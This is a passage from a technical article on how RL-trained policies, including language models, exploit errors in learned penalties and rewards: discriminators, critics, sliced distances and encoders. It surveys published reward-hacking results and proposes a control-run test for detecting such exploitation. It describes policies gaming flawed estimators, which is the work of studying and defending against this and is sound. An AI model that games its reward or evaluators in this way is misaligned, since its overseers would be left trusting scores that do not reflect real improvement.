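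The remedy adds a transport distance to the discriminator's loss, rather than a penalty to the policy. It sorts the eight scores, compares them with eight evenly spaced quantiles of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and uses the average squared gap as the added loss. It also exaggerates the larger score differences before updating the student. With both changes, the top response kept its place in 91.3% of groups, and the 3-billion-parameter student's LMSYS score rose from 48.4 to 50.2. But the method pushes scores apart even when the responses are equally good, so some of the new differences may be arbitrary.

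### Scores that reward longer or shorter episodes

A discriminator that scores every step can favour longer or shorter sequences even if it has learned nothing. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, using simulated robots that learn to imitate an expert. Let D be the discriminator's probability that a step came from the expert. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so each additional step can only add to the total. Another, log D, is never positive, so ending early avoids further losses.

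In their small example, the expert moves from a start to a midpoint and then to the goal. An agent could instead return from the midpoint to the start once before finishing. With the first reward, an ideal discriminator gives 0.69 for the step to the midpoint, 1.10 for the step to the goal and about zero for the step back. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The agent therefore earns more by looping, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the backward step as one the expert never takes.

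They also fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, which gave the agent a reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever it did. In Hopper, a task where a one-legged robot has to keep hopping, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's reward, because staying upright prolonged the episode. A good result with a learned reward may therefore be partly due to the reward's sign. They address this by having the discriminator also score the state that follows the end of an episode, so that it can learn whether stopping there resembles what the expert does.

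This bias doesn't explain the 1,300-token responses in the frozen GAD run, because that discriminator gave one score per response and GRPO removed any constant offset in those scores. A penalty summed over tokens would be more vulnerable. If the estimate were too low by 0.01 on every token, the total would be too low by 3.3 for a 329-token response and by 13 for a 1,300-token one.

### A discriminator as a penalty

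Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a discriminator for a purpose closer to a transport penalty. They train a policy on a proxy reward and penalise its divergence from a base policy. In four control tasks, the penalty compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. These frequencies are hard to compute, so a discriminator estimates d, the logarithm of the ratio of the trained policy's frequency to the base policy's. One version uses d itself to penalise the KL divergence. The other penalises the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and its penalty at each step is proportional to e^d. Underestimating d by 1 therefore cuts that step's penalty by 63%, if nothing else changes.

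The next table gives the median true reward over five runs. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence, but the first compares only the policies' action probabilities in each state, which the code can calculate without a discriminator.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty from a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
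| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

The discriminator's penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks and gave the better result in each, so a learned penalty can work even against a badly flawed reward. However, the table shows results for each method's best coefficient, and finding that coefficient required the true reward. In the tomato task, the two weakest discriminator penalties gave true rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, worse than with no penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report the discriminator's accuracy in those runs, so it isn't clear whether its errors were responsible.

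They checked accuracy only in the insulin task, where they compared the discriminator's output with the exact log-ratio for one trained policy and called it "a good approximation". This is encouraging for that policy but is little evidence of the discriminator's accuracy in the other tasks or on policies from earlier in training. They also had to limit the size of the discriminator's term, because training failed with invalid numbers when they removed the limit. The limit makes the penalty too low for the most unusual behaviour. Raising or lowering the limit tenfold barely changed the results, which suggests that the policies weren't relying on it.

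They also tested a lag by training the discriminator after each policy update instead of before it. Performance fell only slightly in most tasks, but results became much more variable in the pandemic task. In their fifth task, RLHF with a language model, they computed the penalty directly from the two models' probabilities, so the experiments don't show whether a language model would exploit a discriminator used as a penalty.

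A music experiment comes somewhat closer, because its policy generates sequences of tokens. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. Rewarding harmony alone taught it to repeat a few safe chords, despite a KL penalty. They added a reward from a discriminator that compares the model's chords with chords from real songs. In simulated sessions, this made the chords more varied but no less harmonious. However, they measured variety with the chord encoder from one of the reward models the policy had trained against.

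Wu and colleagues deliberately let the discriminator lag behind the policy. After a short warm-up, the discriminator trains only when the average reward it has recently given the policy exceeds 1.0. The reward is −log(1 − D), so this threshold corresponds to a D of about 0.63. The policy can therefore improve against a frozen discriminator until the discriminator rates its chords as slightly more likely to be real than generated. This makes the reward easier to learn, but it also gives the policy time to exploit any error in the discriminator, and they don't measure how much of each rise in the score came from better chords.

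In GAD, the discriminator's score is almost the entire reward, so a response earns little if the discriminator assigns a high probability to its having come from the student. When the score is instead a penalty added to another reward, the policy can gain from a response that the discriminator correctly classifies as unusual, as long as the score understates how unusual it is. Suppose the proxy reward for one response is 0.5 higher than for the rest, and β is 0.1. Under an exact KL penalty, the best policy would raise the odds of this response against the others to about 150 times their value under the reference. If the discriminator's estimate of the log-ratio for this response is only half the true value, the factor rises to about 22,000. The discriminator would still assign a 99.3% probability to the response having come from the policy, while the correct probability is 99.995%.

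The discriminator could underestimate the penalty for one response and be correct for every other, so its overall accuracy would hardly reveal the mistake. The policy can exploit the error even if the penalty is too low only along the path that the proxy reward favours. Retraining the discriminator would correct the error, but the proxy reward would still favour the same response, so the policy could return to it whenever the discriminator lagged behind the policy again.

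## What the cases share, where they differ and how to test a training run

In all seven cases, training optimises a model against an estimate that can be wrong, but the errors have different causes and need different repairs. In the last column of the table, "observed" means optimisation improved an estimate without a matching real improvement. "Inferred" means published runs look like exploitation but have other explanations, and "possible" means only the method's definition or its measured errors suggest exploitation. Wasserstein GANs have two rows because critics and batch estimates err differently.

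| Case | What the code estimates | Source of the error | Direction of the error | Do more samples or compute remove it? | Updated during training? | Route of exploitation | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | How good people would find a response | Responses unlike those in the training comparisons | High for the responses that training selects | More comparisons help slowly | Usually frozen | Produce overrated responses | Observed in language models |
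| Sampled KL penalty | KL divergence from the reference | Text that doesn't come purely from the policy | Low, without limit | No, but correct sampling does | Fixed formula, new samples | Make the sampled tokens improbable | Inferred from negative estimates |
| Sinkhorn penalty | Transport between next-token distributions | Unfinished iterations, pooled tokens, misleading word distances | Low for distant words, with offsets either way | More iterations help, but not with misleading distances | Fixed costs, new solution at each token | Switch to words with too low a penalty | Possible |
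| Wasserstein GAN: critic | Transport between whole outputs | Incomplete training, loose slope limit | Either | Partly | Yes | Move to where the critic is flat or outdated | Possible |
| Wasserstein GAN: batches | Transport between whole outputs | Chance differences between batches | High, but less so for collapsed policies | Extremely slowly | Fixed formula, new samples | Lose variety | Observed in a toy model without a reward |
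| Sliced distance | Transport along lines | Directions that the slices miss or dilute | Low | More fixed directions help, but more redrawn ones don't | Directions fixed or redrawn | Keep the mean and total spread, change the rest | Observed for a related statistic |
| Embedding distance | Transport between vectors | Differences that the encoder ignores | Low for those, high for some harmless changes | No | Usually frozen | Change what the encoder ignores | Observed in image generators |
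| Discriminator | How much likelier a response is under one model than another | Outdated or forgotten comparisons | Either | Retraining helps | Frozen or updated | Outrun it, or return to forgotten responses | Observed in distillation |

### Rewards attract, penalties only fail to restrain

Errors in a reward model directly reward the policy for producing any response whose score is inflated. But an error in a penalty usually matters only where the proxy reward also rises, so the estimator most needs to be accurate there.

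This suggests taking the penalty's features from the reward model itself, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does. Its penalty compares distributions in the reward model's internal feature space and is meant to constrain the policy less than a KL penalty would. If the reward depends on a response only through these features, two responses with identical features get the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by switching between them. But if a bad response has the same features as a good one, the reward model scores it just as highly, and the penalty can't distinguish the two either.

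### Fixed errors and lagging estimates

A policy has to find a fixed error only once and can then exploit it for the rest of training. An estimator that keeps training corrects the errors it can detect, so the policy can keep exploiting those errors only if it keeps changing. Suppose each policy update adds 0.1 to the true distance, and each critic update halves the gap between the true distance and the critic's lower estimate. The estimate settles 0.1 below the true distance with one critic update per policy update, and about 0.014 below with three. If the policy stops changing, the gap shrinks toward zero.

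Developers can therefore reduce the lag by training the critic more or by slowing the policy down. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), which is about training models of an environment, recommends bringing a Wasserstein critic close to its optimum before every update of the model. *Efficient Wasserstein Natural Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) discusses estimating a Wasserstein penalty iteratively, which is highly accurate when the distance changes slowly between updates. A large β ensures that the distance changes slowly, but it also makes the policy's steps smaller and can slow convergence.

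Neither measure affects an encoder's blind spot, which remains however slowly the policy moves.

### The search for a direct demonstration

Seven searches, six of a preprint archive and one of the wider web, found no experiment showing a language-model policy exploiting a transport penalty. The searches were not exhaustive.

Among language-model experiments, those on WPR come closest to testing for exploitation. Na and colleagues varied β on HH-RLHF and found that WPR beat the supervised model across a broad range of values, while training with the other divergences was stable only in narrow ranges. This is mildly reassuring, because severe exploitation should have made the responses worse at some setting. But a penalty that hardly restrains the policy would also give similar results at every β, so the sweep can't rule out that the penalty was underestimated.

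The case closest to a failure comes from simulated robots. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps*, Omura, Mukuta and colleagues (2025) trained policies on recorded data alone. A learned value function scores each action and tends to overrate actions that the data don't contain, much as a reward model overrates unfamiliar responses, so a penalty has to keep the policy near the recorded behaviour. One of their methods estimated a Wasserstein penalty with a critic, and the policies it trained sometimes chose actions far from the recorded ones. After trying penalty coefficients from 0.3 to 30, they also tried 100, 225 and 400, but performance on several datasets stayed poor.

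The next table compares this method with plain imitation of the data and with the paper's own critic-free method. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Imitation only | Critic-based penalty | Penalty from a transport map |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.6 | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 55.2 | 22.6 | 89.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 52.5 | 17.6 | 93.1 |
| Kitchen, complete | 65.0 | 4.2 | 64.2 |

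A strong and accurate penalty should make the policy copy the data and score about as well as imitation. On the last three datasets it scored far lower. A critic that underestimates the distance would produce this pattern, and larger coefficients would fail to help, as with policy C in the opening example. However, Omura and colleagues attribute the failure to the instability of adversarial training, and they don't report the estimated penalty or an independent measurement of the distance. The policy may have exploited the critic, or the two networks may have failed to train together.

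Their alternative uses no critic. It learns a convex function whose gradient maps each recorded action to a new one. Brenier's theorem guarantees that no plan can produce the same new distribution with less average squared movement, so that average is exactly the squared transport distance. The robot follows a second policy trained to imitate the new actions, and the calculation may not be exact for that policy. The theorem requires continuous actions, so the method doesn't apply directly to text.

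*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019), an earlier study, is more favourable to critics. It compared penalties on four simulated robots with five datasets each, and a critic-based Wasserstein penalty did about as well as KL and a kernel-based distance. For every variant and robot, Wu and colleagues searched over six learning rates and five penalty strengths and kept the settings that performed best in the real task. This search discards any settings at which the critic failed, and a developer can't run it without measuring the true reward. The data also came from partly trained policies, while the critic in Omura and colleagues' experiments did worst on datasets that contained successful behaviour.

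### Training runs and measurements for a test

A test for exploitation has to show that the estimated penalty was too low where training ended, and that optimising against the estimate led the policy there. Results at a single β with a single random seed could mislead. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic task, one discriminator-based penalty gave a median true reward of about −54,000 at a coefficient of 0.00001 and −1,150 at 0.00004. At 0.00002, the median was −1,350, but the standard deviation over five runs was about 30,000, so the outcome depended on the seed. Their five language-model runs with the best KL coefficient had win rates from 12% to 54% against the starting model, because one run hacked its reward.

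Developers should train at several values of β, with several seeds at each, and keep the failed runs. Na and colleagues chose β from the values at which training was stable. That is a sensible way to find a good model, but it could discard the runs in which exploitation occurred. β should also stay fixed during each run, because an automatic controller would react to errors in the estimate. Wu, Tucker and Nachum found that one such controller raised its coefficient throughout training because the policy almost never met the target distance.

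At regular intervals, the developer saves the policy and compares the training estimate with measurements that training never used:

- **A fresh critic**, trained from scratch on the saved policy until it stops improving. The developer then measures its score gap on new responses and divides it by the steepest slope found. If no steeper slope exists, the result can't exceed the true distance on average, so a fresh estimate clearly above the training estimate is strong evidence that the latter is too low.
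- **New slices**, including a search for the direction with the largest difference.
- **A held-out encoder**, trained differently from the one in the penalty.
- **Larger samples**, with a comparison between two sets of reference responses as a baseline for the chance differences that *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (2021) also notes in high dimensions.
- **Exact KL**, computed from the full next-token distributions on text sampled purely from the policy.
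- **Diversity**, such as the average distance between several responses to the same prompt.

Slices can also provide an upper bound. *Orthogonal Estimation of Wasserstein Distances* (2019) studies a "projected" distance, which pairs samples by their order along a random line but uses the full distance between the members of each pair. Every such pairing is a valid transport plan, so the projected distance is at least the transport distance between the two batches, while the ordinary sliced distance is at most that. The developer can compute both from the same slices. If they are close, sorting along lines is adequate for that policy; otherwise, the developer needs a full solver.

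Much of this takes little compute compared with training. For WPR, keeping 256 tokens from each model instead of 128 raised the time spent on the penalty from 0.12 to 0.19 hours per 1,000 steps, out of about 4.5 hours in total. A developer could recompute the penalty this way at every saved policy, though a fully converged solution would take longer. Training the fresh critic and generating the extra responses would probably use most of the compute needed for testing.

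The proxy reward provides another check, based on a step in Laidlaw and colleagues' proofs. The rise in average proxy reward, divided by the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy and then squared, is a lower bound on the true chi-squared divergence. If the reward has risen by three standard deviations, the divergence is at least 9, so a discriminator's estimate of 4 is too low. For a transport distance, the lower bound is the rise in average reward divided by the largest difference in reward per unit of transport cost. This amounts to using the reward model as a critic, which measures change in exactly the direction that training pushes the policy. The bound is weak if two texts with nearly the same vector can have very different rewards.

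### The control run

A gap between estimates isn't enough to establish exploitation. Most estimators become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference, so a gap would probably grow even if training didn't use the estimate. The test needs a control policy that moves equally far from the reference without optimising the transport penalty.

The control starts from the same model and trains on the same proxy reward, but with a KL penalty instead of the transport penalty. The developer saves it when its exact KL matches the main run's. The code also computes the transport estimate during the control run but doesn't use it to update the policy. If the estimate comes from a critic, that critic must train on the control's responses on the same schedule as in the main run. Otherwise the developer couldn't tell exploitation from the effects of a badly trained critic.

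The test should compare the gap between the true distance and the training estimate in the main run and the control, rather than the distances themselves. A transport penalty that works properly favours small changes, such as "kitten" for "cat", so at the same KL both the true distance and the estimate should be lower in the main run than in the control. The gap between them should be no larger than the control's.

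The numbers below are invented. Both runs have an early checkpoint with the same estimates, and β is 1 in the main run.

| | Early checkpoint, both runs | End of main run | End of control, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training estimate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fresh critic | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Gap | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

On the training curve, the policy's distance from its reference has stopped growing, but the fresh critic's estimate of that distance has quadrupled. The control's gap grew by 0.3, the error expected at this KL, while the main run's gap grew by 1.8. The difference of 1.5 is evidence of exploitation if it is large compared with the variation between seeds.

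Suppose the proxy reward rose by 1.2 over the same period. The training estimate of the penalty didn't change, so the training objective also rose by 1.2. If the fresh critic is right, the true penalty rose by 1.8, so the true objective fell by 0.6 and the whole apparent improvement came from the error in the estimate.

If the fresh estimate had also risen to 2.4 in the control, the estimator would still be inaccurate and might need replacing, but the test would not have shown that optimising against it caused the error. The control can also hide some exploitation because both runs optimise the same reward. If that reward leads into one of the estimator's blind spots, the control may drift there too. A second control, fine-tuned on unrelated text until it reaches the same KL, would help reveal this.

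### From the measurements to a repair

The measurements can also suggest which error is responsible. Each pattern in the table is relative to the control.

| Pattern | Likely error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh critic is higher, and the gap shrinks when β rises or the critic trains more | The critic lags behind the policy | More critic updates per policy update, a pool of earlier responses |
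| A fresh critic of the same size is no higher, but a larger one is | The critic is too small | A larger critic with more samples |
| New slices are higher than the training slices | Fixed directions leave dimensions unmeasured | Redraw directions at every step |
| New slices stay low, but a full solver on the same vectors gives a much larger distance | Slicing dilutes the change | Wider slices, a search for the worst direction |
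| More Sinkhorn iterations raise the estimate | The iterations stopped too early | More iterations using logarithms, or rescaled costs |
| Diversity falls, and subtracting self-distances raises the penalty relative to earlier policies | Batch estimates favour collapse | Subtract self-distances, use larger batches |
| All measurements with the training encoder agree, but a held-out encoder is higher | The encoder ignores the change | Another encoder, or an added KL term |
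| The training KL estimate is negative or far below the exact KL | The text doesn't come purely from the policy | Unrestricted sampling, masked padding |
| All the distances agree, but the proxy reward rises and human ratings fall | The reward model overrates the responses | Better preference data, a stronger penalty |

Varying β is especially useful for distinguishing a critic's lag from an encoder's blind spot. A larger β slows the policy, so a lagging critic can track it more closely and the gap should shrink. But a larger β can't help a frozen encoder detect a reversed claim. If the gap in the example stayed near 1.9 when β was doubled, the developer should suspect a fixed error rather than a slow critic.

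These patterns can overlap, and a run can have several errors. Retraining from the same starting model with only the suspected part changed tests a diagnosis. If the repair reduces the gap to the control's level and human ratings improve, the diagnosis was probably right. If the gap shrinks to that level but the ratings don't improve, the error was real but may not have mattered much.

### Shared blind spots and the choice of distance

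Agreement between the measurements doesn't prove the penalty is accurate. A fresh critic with the same architecture as the training critic may miss the same differences. Held-out encoders can share a weakness too, as all nine of Cao's did with negation. People reading a sample of responses, especially those with high rewards and low penalties, might catch what every automatic measurement misses.

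A measurement also stops being independent once developers use it to choose between runs. In their language-model experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and found that a policy trained on it could hack it too. Choosing the best of a few dozen runs optimizes the measurement much less than training on it does, but still favours runs whose scores are too high. At least one measurement should therefore stay unused until the end.

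The test also depends on what the developer means by the true distance. Two estimators can disagree because one is wrong or because they measure different things. In *Orthogonal Estimation of Wasserstein Distances*, generators learned to imitate a mixture of 16 Gaussian clusters. Those trained with the sliced distance spread their samples towards the outer clusters, while those trained with the projected distance concentrated them in the central ones. A policy trained on one distance and tested on the other might show a gap even if the code computed both perfectly.

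For text, developers must also choose whether to compare next tokens or whole responses. With KL the choice makes no difference, because the divergences at each token add up to the divergence between complete responses, as Laidlaw and colleagues prove. Transport distances don't add up this way. Suppose the reference model answers a question with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, then gives a page of arguments for that answer. If a policy reverses these proportions but otherwise continues as the reference would, a next-token penalty applies only to the first word, and it may be small because the vectors for "Yes" and "No" may be close together. A whole-response distance would also compare the arguments for one answer with those for the other, so it could be much larger. A developer who wanted the whole-response distance would consider the next-token penalty a severe underestimate,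 while one who only wanted to discourage odd word choices would see no error. Developers need to choose before the run, because afterwards it is easy to dismiss any gap as a difference in definition.
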